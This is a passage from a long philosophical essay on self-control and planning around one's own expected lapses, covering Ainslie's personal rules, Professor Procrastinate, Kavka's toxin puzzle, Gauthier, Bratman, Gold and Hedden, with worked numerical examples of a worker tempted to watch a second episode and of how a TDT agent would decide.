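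How far a person's confidence should fall after a lapse depends on what they believed before. Suppose a former smoker is 90% sure that she has become someone who never smokes. If she is wrong, she expects to smoke on half of all days, so she puts her chance of smoking tomorrow at 5%. If she then smokes one cigarette, she knows she was wrong, and her estimate rises to 50%. Now suppose she had believed that even a successful quitter smokes one day in 20. The same cigarette would raise her estimate from 9.5% to about 29%. A strict standard may make lapses rarer, but it makes each one more discouraging.

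Ainslie thinks people have most to lose when they see a rule as part of their character. A vegetarian who wants to conserve the earth's resources has no strong reason never to slip. One who believes animals are fellow souls may take a single meal of meat as a sign of being a bad person. They can accept that they are bad, find a reason why the meal didn't count, or give up the belief and lose its help in keeping to the rule. Ainslie thinks finding a reason is usually the least damaging response. Bénabou and Tirole also treat this as a limit on self-control, since people can conveniently misremember what they did or blame it on circumstances.

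### When rules do harm

People can also protect their confidence by giving up on one part of life. Ainslie describes a student who tries to speak up in class and loses her nerve. She might see this as a minor failure or as a bad sign for all her attempts to overcome shyness. If she sees it as a bad sign, she has a reason not to try again, because another failure could weaken her courage in other situations. She may come to think of "I can't talk in class" as a fact about herself. This belief protects her confidence elsewhere, but it also keeps her from finding out that she was wrong.

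Keeping resolutions can be limiting too. Ainslie likens someone with a long history of kept and broken resolutions to an old bureaucracy made rigid by its precedents. He mentions people who buy discounted tickets for a concert series and then go to a concert they don't expect to enjoy, because skipping it would mean admitting that the tickets weren't a bargain. One of the novelists in *The Solitaire Principle* meditates for an hour each morning to get herself to write. After 30 days she no longer needs to, but she carries on and wastes 335 hours over the rest of the year. *The Downside of Willpower* (2001), a chapter of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, calls personal rules the most powerful and flexible strategy against hyperbolic discounting, but also the one that can most harm a person's longest-range interests.

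A reader of the blogger's objections worried that TDT might harm people who already judge themselves harshly. If they miss the gym once, they may decide they are the kind of person who doesn't go, feel ashamed, and find it even harder to go next time. The reader thought that people in this pattern first need to learn the opposite of TDT, which is to treat a missed visit as a single event.

But someone who knows in advance that they will dismiss any lapse as a one-off has less reason to avoid it, like the smoker who learned from the angel that she would never smoke again after today. The reader therefore preferred the weaker claim that a choice today makes similar choices more likely but doesn't settle them. Under the tenth-value rule, the worker who watches a second episode gives up 20 points of later benefit. At the next break, 199 more breaks remain, so stopping then is still worth 19.9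 points.

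## How far to trust a forecast of one's own conduct

The reader who raised the question of trust in 2011 also worried about people who can't foresee what they will want. Refusing a doughnut in the morning might have no further effect, or it might leave them so dissatisfied that they eat twice as much in the afternoon. The reader thought that most people, not knowing which will happen, just do what seems best at the time.

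Another reader answered that people can find out by writing down what they do. From their records, this reader learned how little they could eat before hunger distracted them, and that they ate better when they followed rules than when they relied on good judgement. The records were rough, and counted a distracted hour of work the same as a focused one, so the reader also counted finished tasks.

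A third reader suspected that behaving predictably and being good at predicting oneself are different. If so, a record is most useful to someone who behaves consistently but hasn't noticed. It is less useful to someone whose moods vary a lot, because last month's average is a poor guide to what they will do this afternoon.

### How sure the worker has to be

The worker on the coffee break needs one number from such a record, which is *p*, the chance of stopping after the first episode. With one episode worth 10 points, none 6 and two 0, *p* had to be above 60% for starting the show to make sense. For other values, the threshold is

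*p* > (none − two) ÷ (one − two)

How sure the worker must be of stopping after one episode depends heavily on how bad a lapse would be. If watching two episodes were only a nuisance, still worth 4 points, the worker should start whenever *p*, the probability of stopping, is above one third. If it might get them fired and were worth −90 points, they should start only if *p* is above 96%.

In Peterson and Vallentyne's version of sophisticated choice, *p*, the probability that an agent will carry out a plan, can take any value from zero to one. The usual sophisticated chooser sets *p* at zero, and a resolute chooser relies on it being one. Pettigrew reports their objection that resolute choice can therefore apply only to people with perfect self-control, who are rare.

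Suppose the worker starts out thinking every value of *p* is equally likely. After stopping at *s* of *n* breaks, they should estimate *p* at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). When the record is short, a single afternoon can change the decision. After stopping at six of ten breaks, the worker's estimate is 58% and they should skip the show, but after stopping at seven, it is 67% and they should start it.

But the worker can only build up a record by starting the show. At first they put *p* at 50%, so starting is worth 5 points, one less than the dull break. Half the time, though, they will stop, and their estimate will rise to 67%. Starting the show is then worth 0.67 points more than skipping it at every later break. If they try it once, and start it again at later breaks only if they stopped the first time, they come out ahead on average as long as more than three breaks remain after the first. A worker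 who is certain of giving in never starts the show, so they never find out whether they were right.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people should plan around their expected failings. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom Holly Smith introduced in 1978. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 version, he is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. If he accepted, however, he would keep putting the review off, though nothing but himself would stop him from writing it, and it would arrive very late or never. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, second best if he declined, and worst if he accepted and didn't write it. Should he accept?

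Actualists and possibilists agree that he can write the review. Actualists think he should decline, because declining would actually turn out better than accepting. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the dispute as being about which of the things people can do count as relevant options.

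The main argument for actualism is that following possibilist advice can bring about the worst outcome. If a student's life depended on the review, possibilists would still tell the reviewer to accept, even though he would then not write it and the student would die. A friend who knew him well would tell him to decline. Actualism also fits how people think about their own interests. The philosopher Christopher Woodard imagines someone afraid of flying who would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. It is hard to believe that she should buy the ticket just because she could board.

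Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a further duty to decline given that he won't write. They agree that the friend should tell him to decline, but deny that this makes the advice true. Fred Feldman compares the friend to someone dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, one should tell him to turn left.

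A main objection to actualism is that it lets people off too easily. A conscientious colleague would have to take on the review, while Professor Procrastinate escapes the duty because he is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harsher case, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to say that he should kill someone today, even though he could kill nobody.

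Jackson and Pargetter accept that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation of how he can still avoid doing wrong. If he did accept and write, it would be false that he would accept and not write, so he would have no duty to decline. This avoids the contradiction but gives Procrastinate little help in choosing a reply.

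Possibilism can also excuse people. Apathetic Andy could spend tonight playing video games and give his spare money to charity tomorrow, which would be as good as anything else he could do. But he will give the money only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. Possibilists judge his options by what he could do tomorrow, and he could give whatever he does tonight, so they have to permit the video games. On their view, he has no duty to make his later self more reliable.

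How someone should plan depends largely on whether they can settle the later act now. Smith later proposed that a person is able to do something later, in the relevant sense, only if they would do it if they now wanted to. If a firm intention today would get the review written, Procrastinate can't use his habits as an excuse, but if he would fail whatever he intended today, he needs to plan for that failure.

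Both sides usually assume that there is a fact about what he would do, but he is more likely to have only a probability. On Jackson's later view, he should choose the option with the highest expected value. If accepting and writing is worth 10, declining 6, and accepting without writing 0, he faces the worker's problem again and should accept when he is more than 60% likely to write.

### Predicting and deciding

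Predicting what one will freely choose can seem evasive. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White imagines a friend who has come into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that saving it would be better. He explains that he is only forecasting the gambling, not defending it, and that anyone who knows him would make the same forecast.

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a forecast of the choice a person is making has no place in their reasoning. Suppose someone deciding whether to get up predicts that they will stay in bed, and takes this as a reason to get up. Once that reason convinces them, they can no longer believe the prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examines a related argument that a person's willingness to bet on their own choice doesn't reveal how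 likely they think it is, because someone who bets $100 that they will get up can then get up and collect. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rebuts many of the arguments against assigning probabilities to one's own choices and suggests several uses for these probabilities.

White accepts that the person in bed shouldn't use the forecast, but points out that self-management rarely involves forecasts of this kind. In his main example, someone would like to phone their mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel to her. The forecast is about what they will say during the call, and they use it to decide whether to call. White thinks they can reasonably send an email instead.

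Berislav Marušić would call this "epistemic evasion", since the person treats something that is up to them as though it weren't. White replies that the person doubts only whether they can settle it now. What they say on the phone will still be their own choice, and they will still be to blame for it.

In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes predicting from deciding by the reasons each relies on. A tennis player who predicts that she will lose relies on evidence, such as her opponent's record. A player who decides to throw the match relies on what she would gain by losing. Both expect to lose, but they have answered different questions. Having evidence that one will do something, however strong, is not the same as deciding to do it.

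Hieronymi argues that a person can decide something while already certain of the outcome, which many philosophers deny. She starts from what she calls the happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they think they should. Someone may trust a close friend who tells them they will end up adopting a child, and still have to think the decision through. Someone else may agree to testify partly because they are sure they will tell the truth on the stand. An outcome can be certain and still depend on the person's decision, as long as the decision is certain too. Conversely, a patient may have a 30% chance of developing a genetic disease whatever they do, so the outcome is uncertain but they can't control it.

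When a TDT agent expects to pay the driver, its forecast and its later decision rest on the same reasons. Procrastinate's reasons favour writing the review, but his record suggests that he won't. Hieronymi sees this as a kind of disunity, because Procrastinate has to plan around his own future decision as if someone else were going to make it. She thinks he should decline the review. She argues that it would be irresponsible for him to just resolve harder to write it, because "resistance can be recommended only to the strong".

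### When a forecast becomes an excuse

White doesn't think every accurate forecast justifies a second-best plan. His character Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to eventually let out one that a friend has just told him, so he reveals it now, while it will make him popular. Similarly, a patient who expects to abandon a diet sees no point in passing up pizza at lunch. Both may be right about the future, but they seem to be making excuses.

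White's explanation depends on why someone prefers the second-best plan to the worst outcome. The person who emails their mother wants to avoid hurting her, which is also a reason to phone and be kind. Pierre wants to be popular, which was never a good enough reason to betray his friend. White's rule lets people use a forecast of failure to limit the damage, but not to claim a benefit they would have to give up if they were more reliable. So Procrastinate may decline because accepting would leave the book without a review, but a free weekend shouldn't count in favour of declining. Similarly, the worker may skip the show to protect the afternoon's work, but may not use the forecast that they will give in tomorrow as a reason to watch a second episode today.

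Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, object that White's rule makes people treat their own faults differently from other people's. They think the right choice depends on whether a promise or rule is involved. A dieter can sensibly eat a small snack now to avoid buying junk food later, but someone keeping a religious fast can't use that reasoning, because the fast forbids both. If Procrastinate had promised to write the review, he couldn't drop it for a project he was more likely to finish. People may still break a promise when enough is at stake, so a gambling addict may skip a friend's party in a casino if going might ruin his family.

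Schwenkler and Bierson apply this to rules that people set for themselves. An ex-smoker expects to smoke when he meets an old friend, and considers bringing good cigarettes because the friend's are terrible. If he quit by making a rule never to smoke, they think he would be confused to plan for breaking it. But bringing better cigarettes could make sense if he quit because each cigarette did him more harm than it was worth.

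### Forecasts that confirm themselves

The worker's record shows how often they have stopped, but Ainslie's theory of recursive self-prediction implies that their willingness to stop may depend on what they expect themselves to do.

Two opposite forecasts can both be correct. Suppose a second episode is worth 2 points to the worker on 30% of breaks, 8 on 50%, and 20 on the other 20%. Suppose also that protecting a plan is worth 12 points if they expect to keep it every time, and that this value falls in proportion to their confidence.

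A worker who expects to stop 80% of the time values the plan at 9.6 points. They resist a pull of 2 or 8 but give in to a pull of 20, so they stop at 80% of breaks, as they expected. A worker who expects to stop only 30% of the time values the plan at 3.6 points. They resist only a pull of 2, so they stop at 30% of breaks, and their forecast is also correct.

Forecasts between 30% and 80% don't last. A worker who starts out 70% sure they won't give in will do better than they expected and move up to 80%, while one who starts at 60% will do worse and fall to 30%. Someone who feels 95% sure will still give in on the worst days, and if they keep an honest record, they will lower their forecast to 80%.

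The distrustful worker may be stuck. At 30%, the show isn't worth starting, so they skip it and collect no new evidence. Their old record accurately shows how they behave when they expect to fail, but not how they would behave if they trusted themselves.

### When to bind oneself

Hieronymi thinks the best response to an expected failure is usually to make the right choice easier to carry out. A parent who can't bear to let a child cry can leave the house and let their partner handle bedtime. Procrastinate could bet someone that he will finish the review. These measures have drawbacks, and Bermúdez treats the choice as one between the larger reward minus the drawbacks of securing it, and going ahead without help.

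Suppose a colleague can reliably make the worker stop after one episode, but the bother and embarrassment take away *δ* points. The worker then gets 10 − *δ*. Without the colleague, the worker gets 10*p* from starting the show or 6 from skipping it, whichever is higher.

| Chance of stopping unaided | Best plan without help | Value of that plan | Most that help is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Skip the show | 6 | 4 |
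| 60% | Either | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | Start the show | 8 | 2 |
| 95% | Start the show | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Help is worth no more to someone with a 30% chance of stopping than to someone with a 60% chance, because both can fall back on the dull break. It is worth more when a person can't avoid the temptation, as Ulysses couldn't because his way home led past the Sirens. If the worker had a 30% chance of stopping and couldn't skip the first episode, help would be worth up to 7 points.

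The worker should include the loss from inflexibility in *δ*. Suppose that on one day in ten the deadline moves during the first episode, which makes a second harmless and raises the value of watching two to 15 points. If a colleague insisted on the original plan, the worker would lose an extra half a point per break on average.

People can also be too reluctant to bind themselves because they are preparing to fail. In White's example, Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full pack, since she will probably relapse and would then save about $10. If quitting is worth $5,000 to her, throwing the pack away is worth it even if it raises her chance of success by only 0.2 percentage points. White suspects that the arithmetic isn't the only reason keeping it is wrong, because a person trying to quit should put success ahead of making failure cheaper.

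A penalty may be needed only temporarily. Suppose the worker who stops at 30% of breaks agrees to pay the colleague a forfeit worth 5 points whenever they watch a second episode. On days when the pull is 8, holding out is now worth 3.6 + 5, or 8.6 points, so they stop. They now stop at 80% of breaks and pay the forfeit at the rest, which gives them an average of 7 points, one more than the dull break. Once they expect to stop 80% of the time, protecting the plan is worth 9.6 points, enough to outweigh a pull of 8 without the forfeit, so they can drop it. But this works only if they come to trust themselves. A worker who thinks they stop only because of the forfeit, like the child of strict parents in Bénabou and Tirole's model, will still expect to fail without it and will go back to stopping at 30% of breaks when it ends.

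## Whether the later self has reason to follow an earlier plan

While the forfeit is in place, the worker has an obvious reason to stop after one episode. Now suppose there is no forfeit. The worker remembers planning to stop, has learned nothing new and is thinking clearly, but would rather watch another. Philosophers disagree about whether the plan gives the worker any reason to stop.

### The toxin puzzle

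*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which the person's wishes stay the same. A billionaire has a vial of toxin that would make someone painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay a person $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention. Once the money arrives, the person may change their mind and keep it without drinking the toxin.

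The offer is hard to take up, even though most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. Someone who plans to collect the money and then skip the toxin doesn't intend to drink it, and the contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman to punish them if they don't drink. They have to intend, without such help, to do something they will have no reason to do when the time comes.

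Kavka thinks it is impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to form the intention to drink the toxin. On his view, an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, and not a command that people can give themselves. The million-dollar prize gives the person a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. People can't believe something just because believing it would benefit them, and Kavka thinks intentions are limited in a similar way.

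The case resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, with the scanner playing the driver's role. An agent that foresees its own reasoning can intend to drink only if that reasoning will lead it to drink the next day. If a TDT agent's intention depends on its later choice in this way, it drinks. Suppose it would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. Drinking is then better if it raises the chance that the scanner finds the intention by more than about one percentage point. But in one version of Kavka's story, an investigator discovers that past winners drank less often than past losers. A TDT agent that expected the same pattern to hold for itself would not drink.

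### Better off than with no commitment

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that the person should drink the toxin. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* lists him and McClennen as the most prominent dissenters on the puzzle. Gauthier's argument begins with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and a neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together, but the neighbour will help only if the farmer is going to return the favour. The farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so reputation doesn't matter, and the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. A farmer who always does whatever is best from that point on can't sincerely promise to help, and so harvests alone.

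Gauthier concludes that this farmer is deliberating badly. He judges a way of deliberating by how well people's lives go when they use it, counting both the acts it recommends and the options it opens up, such as sincere promises. On his view, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating recommends it. Gauthier adds that if it would convince the billionaire, a person should be willing to spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning. Making up one's mind to drink gets the same money without the uncomfortable night. An objector can say that making up one's mind is rational but drinking is not. Gauthier replies that rational people would then have to overcome their own rationality.

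He thinks people should keep a commitment if and only if, when the time comes, they expect to be better off keeping it than if they had made no commitment at all. Someone who offered $100 for an object should pay it even if the seller would have accepted $50, provided the object is worth $100 to them. Someone who promised to meet a friend for no important reason, but forgot they needed the time to prepare for a crucial interview, should break the promise. The person who drinks the toxin meets his condition for keeping a commitment because they are ill for a day but a million dollars richer.

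Gauthier's test causes trouble when a commitment involves risk. In another of his examples, the farmer's life has a value of 5 without any help. If the two exchange help, the farmer has an 80% chance of 8 and a 20% chance of 0, or 6.4 on average, so promising to return the help looks worthwhile. But if the farmer is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves them with 0 instead of the 5 they would have had without making it, so the test tells them to refuse. The neighbour foresees this and can expect only 8 from helping, against 9 from not helping, so the farmer gets no help.

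The unlucky farmer is in much the same position as the agent who lost the toss in counterfactual mugging. A TDT agent would refuse in both cases, because the bad luck doesn't depend on its choice, while a UDT agent would keep to the policy that looked best beforehand. Gauthier proposes committing to a general policy instead of a single promise. A farmer who makes many such exchanges can honour the unlucky ones, because the policy overall leaves the farmer better off than having none.

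But a policy can't justify an act whose harm to the agent would outweigh all the policy's benefits. Parfit (2001) imagines someone who protects their freedom by becoming a person who ignores threats. An enemy knows this but, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow both of them up unless the person hands over a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore the threat and die. Under his later view, a disposition justifies an act only if the person has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made their life go better. By that standard, the agent who finds a bomb in MacAskill's Left box should pay $100 for the other box.

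### How the plan will look afterwards

Bratman thinks it would be irrational to drink the toxin, although he also believes that plans should count in later decisions. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he starts from the fact that people make partial plans in advance and fill them in later. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare place his view between sophisticated choice, which allows people to give in to temptation, and a strong form of resolute choice, which makes the person acting too much like a machine locked into a plan. Bratman adds a no-regret condition, under which a person should keep to a plan if they would be glad afterwards to have kept to it and would regret having abandoned it.

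Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, explains how this condition distinguishes the toxin puzzle from temptation. Once the money is in the bank, a person would regret drinking the toxin but not refusing it. Because they know this in advance, they can't form the intention to drink. The worker on the coffee break, by contrast, would again wish after a second episode that they had stopped at one, so they should stop after the first.

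The worker's later preference for the second episode therefore isn't final, because the worker will change their mind again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bratman allows exceptions to the rule of avoiding regret, since regret can be misguided. The condition seems to work against Parfit's hitchhiker, though. Once safe in town, a traveller would expect to regret handing over $1,000, so one who followed the condition couldn't intend to pay and would be left in the desert.

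Hinchman objects that expected regret is sometimes irrelevant. Suppose someone is about to join a cult that will make them hate their parents. They plan to spend a week with their parents first, to show that they love them. They expect to regret that week for the rest of their life, but this is no reason to cancel it. Hinchman suggests that they instead imagine looking back with the outlook that led them to make the plan, and ask whether they would regret having trusted their earlier intention.

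This answer works for the cult case, but people should take some changes of outlook into account in advance. Someone who thinks suburbs are for sell-outs may expect to feel differently after having children, and Hinchman accepts that it can be irrational to ignore such a change. A person making a plan therefore has to judge which of their future attitudes should count. Regret alone isn't enough to decide this, because the cult member and the contented suburban parent may both sincerely regret what they did before they changed.

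### Can deciding create a reason?

Another objection to views like Bratman's and Gauthier's is that people can't give themselves reasons just by deciding. If they could, someone might make a foolish act reasonable by choosing it in advance. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Verbeek discusses two attempts to avoid it.

The philosopher John Broome holds that a decision creates no new reason. It only requires the person either to carry it out or to give it up. This view avoids bootstrapping, but a worker who wants to watch another episode can satisfy the requirement by changing the plan.

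Govert den Hartogh compares the earlier self to a doctor. A patient has reason to take the antibiotics a doctor prescribes, because the doctor is better placed to judge. Similarly, someone walking past a bar full of friends can defer to the decision they made before they heard the singing. The earlier decision loses its authority if the later self learns something important or can judge the matter just as well.

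Verbeek agrees that this explains many cases but thinks decisions can also create other reasons. Suppose a mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and Jane on tails. If the coin lands tails, giving Peter the treat would now be unfair, but only because of what she decided. She could just as well have assigned the sides the other way round.

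Den Hartogh's comparison is useful when the later self is likely to make a mistake. If the worker now thinks they can watch another episode and still finish tonight, the self who made the plan may well have known better. But if the worker now cares less about finishing, the earlier self isn't an authority on how much finishing should matter, just as a doctor can tell a patient how to get well but can't say that a patient who would rather stay ill has made a medical error.

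### Resolutions and the tempted self

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and Gauthier hold that being rational means following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, even when it calls for an act that doesn't. On the coffee break, the worker tempted by a second episode still prefers one episode to none, and sophisticated choice would have allowed none. Resolute choice therefore leaves even the tempted self better off than if the earlier self had distrusted it. McClennen's defence of resolute choice doesn't assume that the earlier self is wiser.

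The worker should stop by Gauthier's test too, since they are better off than if they had never planned to watch one episode. But Gauthier explicitly leaves aside cases in which a person's values change, and says that such a change can be a good reason to reconsider. The tempted worker can also point out that they have already watched the first episode, and that nothing they do now can change that.

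Gold's *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* describes the philosopher Richard Holton's account of willpower. In this account, a resolution is an intention that someone forms to withstand inclinations they expect to have later, and willpower consists in not reconsidering it. Reconsidering matters because, according to evidence Holton discusses, tempted people often change their minds about what would be best, as well as about what they want. A worker who reconsiders whether to watch the second episode is likely to decide to watch it. If they don't reconsider, they don't have to act against a new judgement that watching it would be better.

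Gold finds this puzzling. It makes sense not to reconsider an ordinary decision, because doing so would take time and probably lead to the same answer. But people make resolutions precisely when they expect to want something different later. Remembering a resolution to stop therefore suggests to the worker that stopping goes against their present preferences. A worker who cares only about those preferences should abandon the resolution. On the orthodox view that Bermúdez describes, only the utilities a person assigns at the moment of choice count, and declining to reconsider doesn't change them.

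### Jo's examination

Gold's solution is to treat a person over time as a team. In an example that Gold devised with the economist Robert Sugden, Jo has an exam on the third day and must choose on each of the first two whether to study or rest. A day's study costs that day's Jo 3 points and gives the Jo who takes the exam 5. Each day's Jo cares about the others but counts her own experience double. The payoffs for the first two days' selves (the first day's first) are:

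| | Studies on day two | Rests on day two |
|---|---|---|
| Studies on day one | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Rests on day one | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which resting takes the place of defecting.

TDT and team reasoning can both lead Jo to study. A TDT agent still tries to get the most points for today's self. If its choices on the two days match with probability *q*, studying is worth *q* − (1 − *q*) and resting is worth 2(1 − *q*), so it studies when *q* is above 75%. A team reasoner instead changes her goal. In Gold's account, Jo asks what she should do as a person who lasts through all three days, and gives every day's experience equal weight.

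In this version of the exam, a team-minded Jo should study today whatever she expects to do tomorrow, because 5 points are worth more than 3. Gold finds that unrealistic, since people don't usually start a demanding plan unless they expect to finish it. So Gold changes the exam to a pass-or-fail test, worth 10 points, that Jo passes only if she studies on both days. Studying on both days gives the team 4 points, studying on one gives −3, and resting gives 0. If *p* is the chance that tomorrow's Jo will also think as part of the team, she should study today when

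4*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0

which means that *p* must be more than 3/7, or about 43%. Gold thinks many temptations have this structure because people want results they can notice. Someone who wants to fit into a dress may see no point in skipping one dessert unless they expect to skip plenty more.

On this account, a resolution helps by reminding the later self that it belongs to a person with longer-term interests. Jo can reopen the question on the second day and still decide to study, as long as she thinks about it from that person's point of view. Gold cites experiments in which people who felt more connected to their future selves were more patient, and in which strengthening that feeling increased patience. These experiments support the idea that identifying with one's whole life affects behaviour, but they don't show that failing to do so is irrational. Gold agrees that a self who gives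 in may be pursuing its own aims efficiently, and leaves open why it ought to adopt the person's aims instead.

### Two selves or one?

Thoma also uses the dilemma about separate selves to object to the idea that people can make deals with themselves. Suppose someone goes to a conference in a beautiful city, planning to work in the evenings. They would have stayed home if they hadn't expected to keep to the plan. Once they arrive, friends invite them for cocktails on the beach, and they come to think that enjoying the city would be better than working.

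If the earlier and later selves are like two people, they never made a deal, because the later self wasn't around to agree to one. Thoma compares this to a neighbour who harvests your field without asking while you nap. It would be nice to return the favour, but you don't owe it.

If the earlier and later selves are one person, that person has changed their mind. Someone who used to dislike driving and now enjoys it can drop their plans to avoid it. And if the person at the conference is cooperating with themselves, the other party to the deal no longer wants them to keep it.

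Bratman can answer the second part of the dilemma if the change of mind is temporary, because the person will soon wish they had worked. That answer doesn't help if they go on thinking the beach was better. Gold can answer the first part by saying that the later self acts as a member of the team rather than repaying a debt. But a self that doesn't identify with the team needs a further reason to join it.

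Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman suggest that resoluteness may be unnecessary. In their example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. No single extra second online will stop them from finishing the memo, but enough seconds will. If they still want to finish, they have a reason to stop surfing at some acceptable point, whether or not they planned when to stop. On this view, they should go back to work because of a goal they have now, and they wouldn't have that reason if they no longer cared about the work.

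### The Russian nobleman

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, denies that rationality makes any demands on a person across time. Hedden argues that what someone rationally ought to do depends on their present beliefs and desires, and must be something they can do and believe to be fully under their control. Only the decisions they can make now meet these conditions, so a sequence of acts that stretches over years can't be rational or irrational in its own right.

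Hedden illustrates this with a case adapted from Parfit. A 20-year-old Russian nobleman will inherit $100,000 at 60. He is a fervent leftist but expects to be an equally fervent rightist by then. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to donate, whatever he does at the other age. But if he donates at both ages, the donations cancel out, and at both ages he would prefer keeping all the money to that outcome.

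If the young man thinks his decision now will make no difference to what he does at 60, Hedden sees nothing irrational in signing the contract, or in donating to the other side 40 years later. When two prisoners each defect, people don't call the pair irrational, and Hedden thinks the same applies to the man's younger and older selves. But if the young man knew he could bind his older self, he should sign the contract and rule out the later donation.

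One could reply that a rational person should be able to bind their later self by deciding. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) surveys two kinds of argument for this ability. One defends not reconsidering a decision, as Holton does. The other defends acting on a beneficial way of deliberating, as Gauthier and McClennen do. If either kind succeeds, precommitment may be a needlessly roundabout way to get what a rational agent could achieve by resolving to follow the plan.

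Andreou also questions whether one can judge a moment in isolation. What someone is doing at a given moment usually depends on more than what happens then. A person lacing up their running shoes might be training for a marathon or going out to buy milk, depending on what they are disposed to do next. Andreou suggests that the apparent conflict between good acts and good ways of deliberating may come from judging acts moment by moment but ways of deliberating as a whole. If we judge both the same way, they won't conflict. Hedden could accept this and insist on judging both moment by moment, so Andreou's argument doesn't refute the view that only present decisions matter.

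### When a TDT agent's goals change

As on Hedden's view, a TDT agent makes one choice at a time and judges it by the goals it has then. While its goals stay the same, it will choose as its earlier self expected, without needing a duty to that self. But once its goals change, the procedure doesn't require it to use the old ones.

Suppose the young nobleman leaves a letter asking his older self to give $50,000 to the left. Nothing he wants at 60 depends on whether he gives the money, so if he follows TDT, he throws the letter away. He would do as the letter asks if he instead followed a rule like Meacham's, which judges strategies by a person's initial values. But TDT doesn't include that rule, and the older man would need a separate argument for letting his youthful values decide.

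TDT can still lead a changed self to keep a plan when doing so serves its new goals. Suppose that after the first episode, the worker now values watching two episodes at 10, one at 6 and none at 0. Suppose also that the earlier self started the show only because it predicted that the worker would stop, and that such predictions are right with probability *p*. The worker is in the same position as the traveller who has reached town. If the worker's computation outputs "stop", their expected value is 6*p*, because the earlier self would not have started the show if it had wrongly predicted that they would carry on. If it outputs "carry on", their expected value is 10(1 − *p*), because the earlier self would have started the show only if it had wrongly predicted that they would stop. Stopping is better when *p* is above 62.5%.

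This gives the tempted worker a reason to stop that Thoma's dilemma doesn't apply to. They stop because a worker who was going to keep watching would probably never have seen the first episode. They owe their earlier self nothing and don't have to agree with it. A causal theorist will object, as in the hitchhiker case, that the first episode is already over.

The argument also requires the earlier self to have acted on a forecast of what the later self would do. A naive worker would have started the show regardless, so their tempted later self doesn't have this reason to stop. With the first episode guaranteed, continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 6. A TDT agent in that position watches the second episode unless enough later breaks depend on the same choice.

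The nobleman's two selves could cooperate in the same way. Suppose each values an unopposed donation to his own side at 3, no donations at 1, two donations at 0 and an unopposed donation to the other side at −2. The young man will hold back only if he predicts that the older man would do the same in return. If such predictions are right with probability *p*, an older man who would return the favour can expect *p*, and one who would donate anyway can expect 3(1 − *p*). The older man should therefore return the favour if *p* is above 75%. The young man should hold back only if he is more than two-thirds sure that his older self will. Probably few people of 20 can forecast their conduct at 60 that well.

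Even with a perfect forecast, the two selves need an outcome that both prefer to what they would get without trust. Keeping the money is such an outcome, but giving $50,000 to the left isn't. The letter might still move the older man if he feels loyal to the person he used to be or likes to think of his life as a whole, in which case he would be acting on something he cares about at 60.
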